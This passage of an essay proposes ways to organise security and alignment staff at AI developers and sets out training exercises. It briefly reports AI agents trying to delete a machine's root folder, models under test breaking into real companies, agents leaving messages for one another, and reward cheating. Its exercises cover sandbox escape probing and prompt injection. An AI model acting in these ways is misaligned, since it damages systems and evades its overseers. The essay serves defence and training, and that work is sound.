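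Another explanation is that employers don't pay security staff to think about alignment. Their managers judge them on ransomware, data breaches and compliance. The IBM interviews support this indirectly, since developers there prioritized risks to the product's performance, adoption or regulatory compliance. If incentives are the main cause, interest should rise when misaligned models start causing incidents that security staff have to handle. Surveys of security staff from before and after the events of summer 2026 could test this, but nobody has published any.

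Security staff also had some reason to give alignment low priority. As late as September 2025, Sinha, Grimes and colleagues wrote in *From Firewalls to Frontiers* that misaligned systems appeared to pose very little risk, or showed misalignment only in artificial scenarios. That view was reasonable at the time, but it became much harder to defend after models under test broke into real companies.

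Unfamiliar vocabulary may be a barrier too, though not only for security staff. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that 63% of the AI experts surveyed did not know the term "instrumental convergence", the idea that agents with very different goals would seek some of the same things, such as resources or protection from being switched off. Experts who knew fewer such concepts tended to worry less. The paper suggests that unfamiliarity causes the scepticism, but people who find the subject unconvincing may simply not read about it.

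The last common explanation is that security staff see no way into the field. Anthropic, at least, seems fairly open to them, because the security engineer's post requires no background in machine learning, only a "passion for AI safety". Elsewhere, a security analyst who becomes interested in alignment may have trouble finding a job that involves both fields.

A network engineer can close an outbound connection properly without being interested in alignment. That interest matters when the job involves judging a model's conduct, because an engineer who thinks misalignment is science fiction won't look for it.

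### Four ways to organise the staff

Separate teams that pass problems to each other in writing are the easiest arrangement to set up, because nobody has to change jobs. At IBM, a separate cybersecurity team flagged one developer's agent for trying to find and delete the root folder, which contains everything else on a machine. Another developer's agent depended on a tool with a vulnerability, but the team that owned the tool told the developer's team that fixing it was not a priority, so the developer's team had to find a workaround.

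Separating the teams mostly causes delay, but it also leaves some problems that neither team accepts. Fifteen of the 35 developers at IBM said they had limited responsibility for some risks, because another team had built the relevant part or because they considered the risk outside their job. Managers can check the records for signs of this failure, such as reports that nobody has accepted, or two teams reporting the same problem without knowing about each other. Each hand-off should name a person who has agreed to deal with the problem.

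An organisation can instead place engineers inside a research team. Anthropic's sandboxing engineers belong to its research organisation and build the sandboxes where researchers run AI-generated code. They are infrastructure engineers outside the security team, but they work with that team to keep the sandboxes secure. Because these engineers hear about an experiment while researchers are still planning it, they can design suitable limits before it starts.

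The advertised salary is $300,000 to $405,000, so this is expensive for an organisation that runs few experiments. The engineers may also come to share the researchers' priorities and deadlines. If so, exceptions to the sandbox's rules will accumulate, and the security team will learn about new outside connections from its alarms instead of from colleagues. To prevent this, the security team should review the exceptions and contribute to the engineers' appraisals.

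Joint teams put both kinds of specialist on the same task. *Research Engineer / Scientist, Frontier Red Team (Cyber)*, an Anthropic job advertisement, seeks deep expertise in cybersecurity and experience of technical research on language-model agents. Sample projects include simulations in which AI defenders compete against AI attackers. The team studies what models can do in cybersecurity and doesn't guard Anthropic's own systems, but the same mix of skills would suit a team that tests deployed agents.

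Sinha and colleagues make the strongest case for joint red teams. They compare 99 papers on AI red teaming with 69 on cybersecurity red teaming. None of the cybersecurity papers described exploiting an AI component. All the AI papers did, but none described scanning a system, analysing its ordinary vulnerabilities or agreeing on rules before starting. An attacker will use whichever weakness is easiest to exploit, so a team that tests only part of the system doesn't imitate an attacker well. However, published papers may not reflect what working red teams do.

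Others argue that AI differs so much from ordinary software that putting its red teams under cybersecurity would impose the wrong structure while the field is changing quickly. Sinha and colleagues reply that attackers don't distinguish between an AI problem and a software problem. That reply answers the objection for attacks, but it works less well when a model misbehaves without an attacker, as happened in many of the 2026 failures. A joint team should therefore set aside time to test the agent on ordinary tasks, where nobody is trying to make it fail.

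The main difficulty with a joint team is finding the people. If no candidate has both skills, a pair hired at the midpoints of Anthropic's advertised ranges for a security engineer and an alignment researcher would cost about $770,000 a year. A manager can check whether both halves of the team are contributing by sorting its findings by type. If nearly all of them are prompts that produce bad text, or nearly all are server flaws, probably only one half is.

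Rotation moves people between alignment research and security work for a fixed period. The closest real example is Anthropic's emergency effort in spring 2026, which temporarily moved some researchers into safeguards and security but was not a regular programme. Rotation spreads knowledge and personal contacts, which are valuable when an alarm goes off at night, but it also interrupts people's main work. Somebody who needs two months to become useful and stays for six spends a third of the rotation learning. When rotation fails, nobody understands the access rules or owns the credentials that former members left behind.

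An AI developer's experiments change too often for written requests to keep up, so placing engineers in research and setting up a joint testing team seem worth the money. Rotation can supplement these but can't replace permanent staff. A company that runs a few agents bought from others would do well enough with separate teams, as long as someone on each team knows whom to call on the other.

### What a short course should teach

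Each specialist needs to know enough about the other's subject to notice a problem and describe it accurately. Anthropic looks for something similar in a *Security Labs Engineer*, counting experience with machine-learning systems as a plus if it allows "grounded conversations with researchers". Existing programmes don't always aim to teach this. Anthropic's fellowship provides funding and mentorship for work on AI security, but its advertisement emphasises using AI to defend code and infrastructure, which is a different skill from controlling an agent.

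A minimal course for alignment researchers could use one working agent throughout:

1. List every credential the agent can use and every machine it can reach, then try to reach the internet from its sandbox, including through other machines.
2. Give the agent its own account and remove permissions until it can only just do its job.
3. Move a rule from the prompt into code, and check that the forbidden action fails even when the model attempts it.
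4. Agree on rules for a red-team exercise, including which systems are off limits and how to report a flaw to the owner.
5. Rehearse an incident by stopping the agent, cancelling its credentials, saving the logs and telling the right people.

Security engineers need more practice with experiments:

1. Train a small model with a faulty reward and watch it learn to cheat.
2. Run the same test many times, calculate a failure rate with its margin of error, and repeat it with a different prompt and harness.
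3. Compare what a model wrote in its reasoning with what it did, and learn why the two may differ.
4. Attack a model with prompt injections, then decide how to limit the damage, since no patch will remove the weakness completely.

The fourth exercise matters because security engineers are used to fixing a flaw with a small change to the code. Sinha and colleagues advise treating weaknesses of this kind as a class, since new examples will keep appearing, and surrounding the model with several layers of defence.

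Both courses consist mainly of exercises because people seem to learn these subjects better by doing them, although the evidence is thin. Kakkad and colleagues built two capture-the-flag challenges about poisoned training data, and their survey of students found that the challenges interested them. The survey can't show whether anyone became better at defending a system. *Are You Sure?* also recommends that users practise in simulators, as pilots do.

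An employer can test whether its training course worked by planting a fault in a practice system a few months later. Researchers and engineers pass if they report the problem to the right specialist before letting the agent continue. A researcher who finds an open connection doesn't have to know how to close it, and an engineer who sees agents leaving messages for one another doesn't have to explain why they do it.
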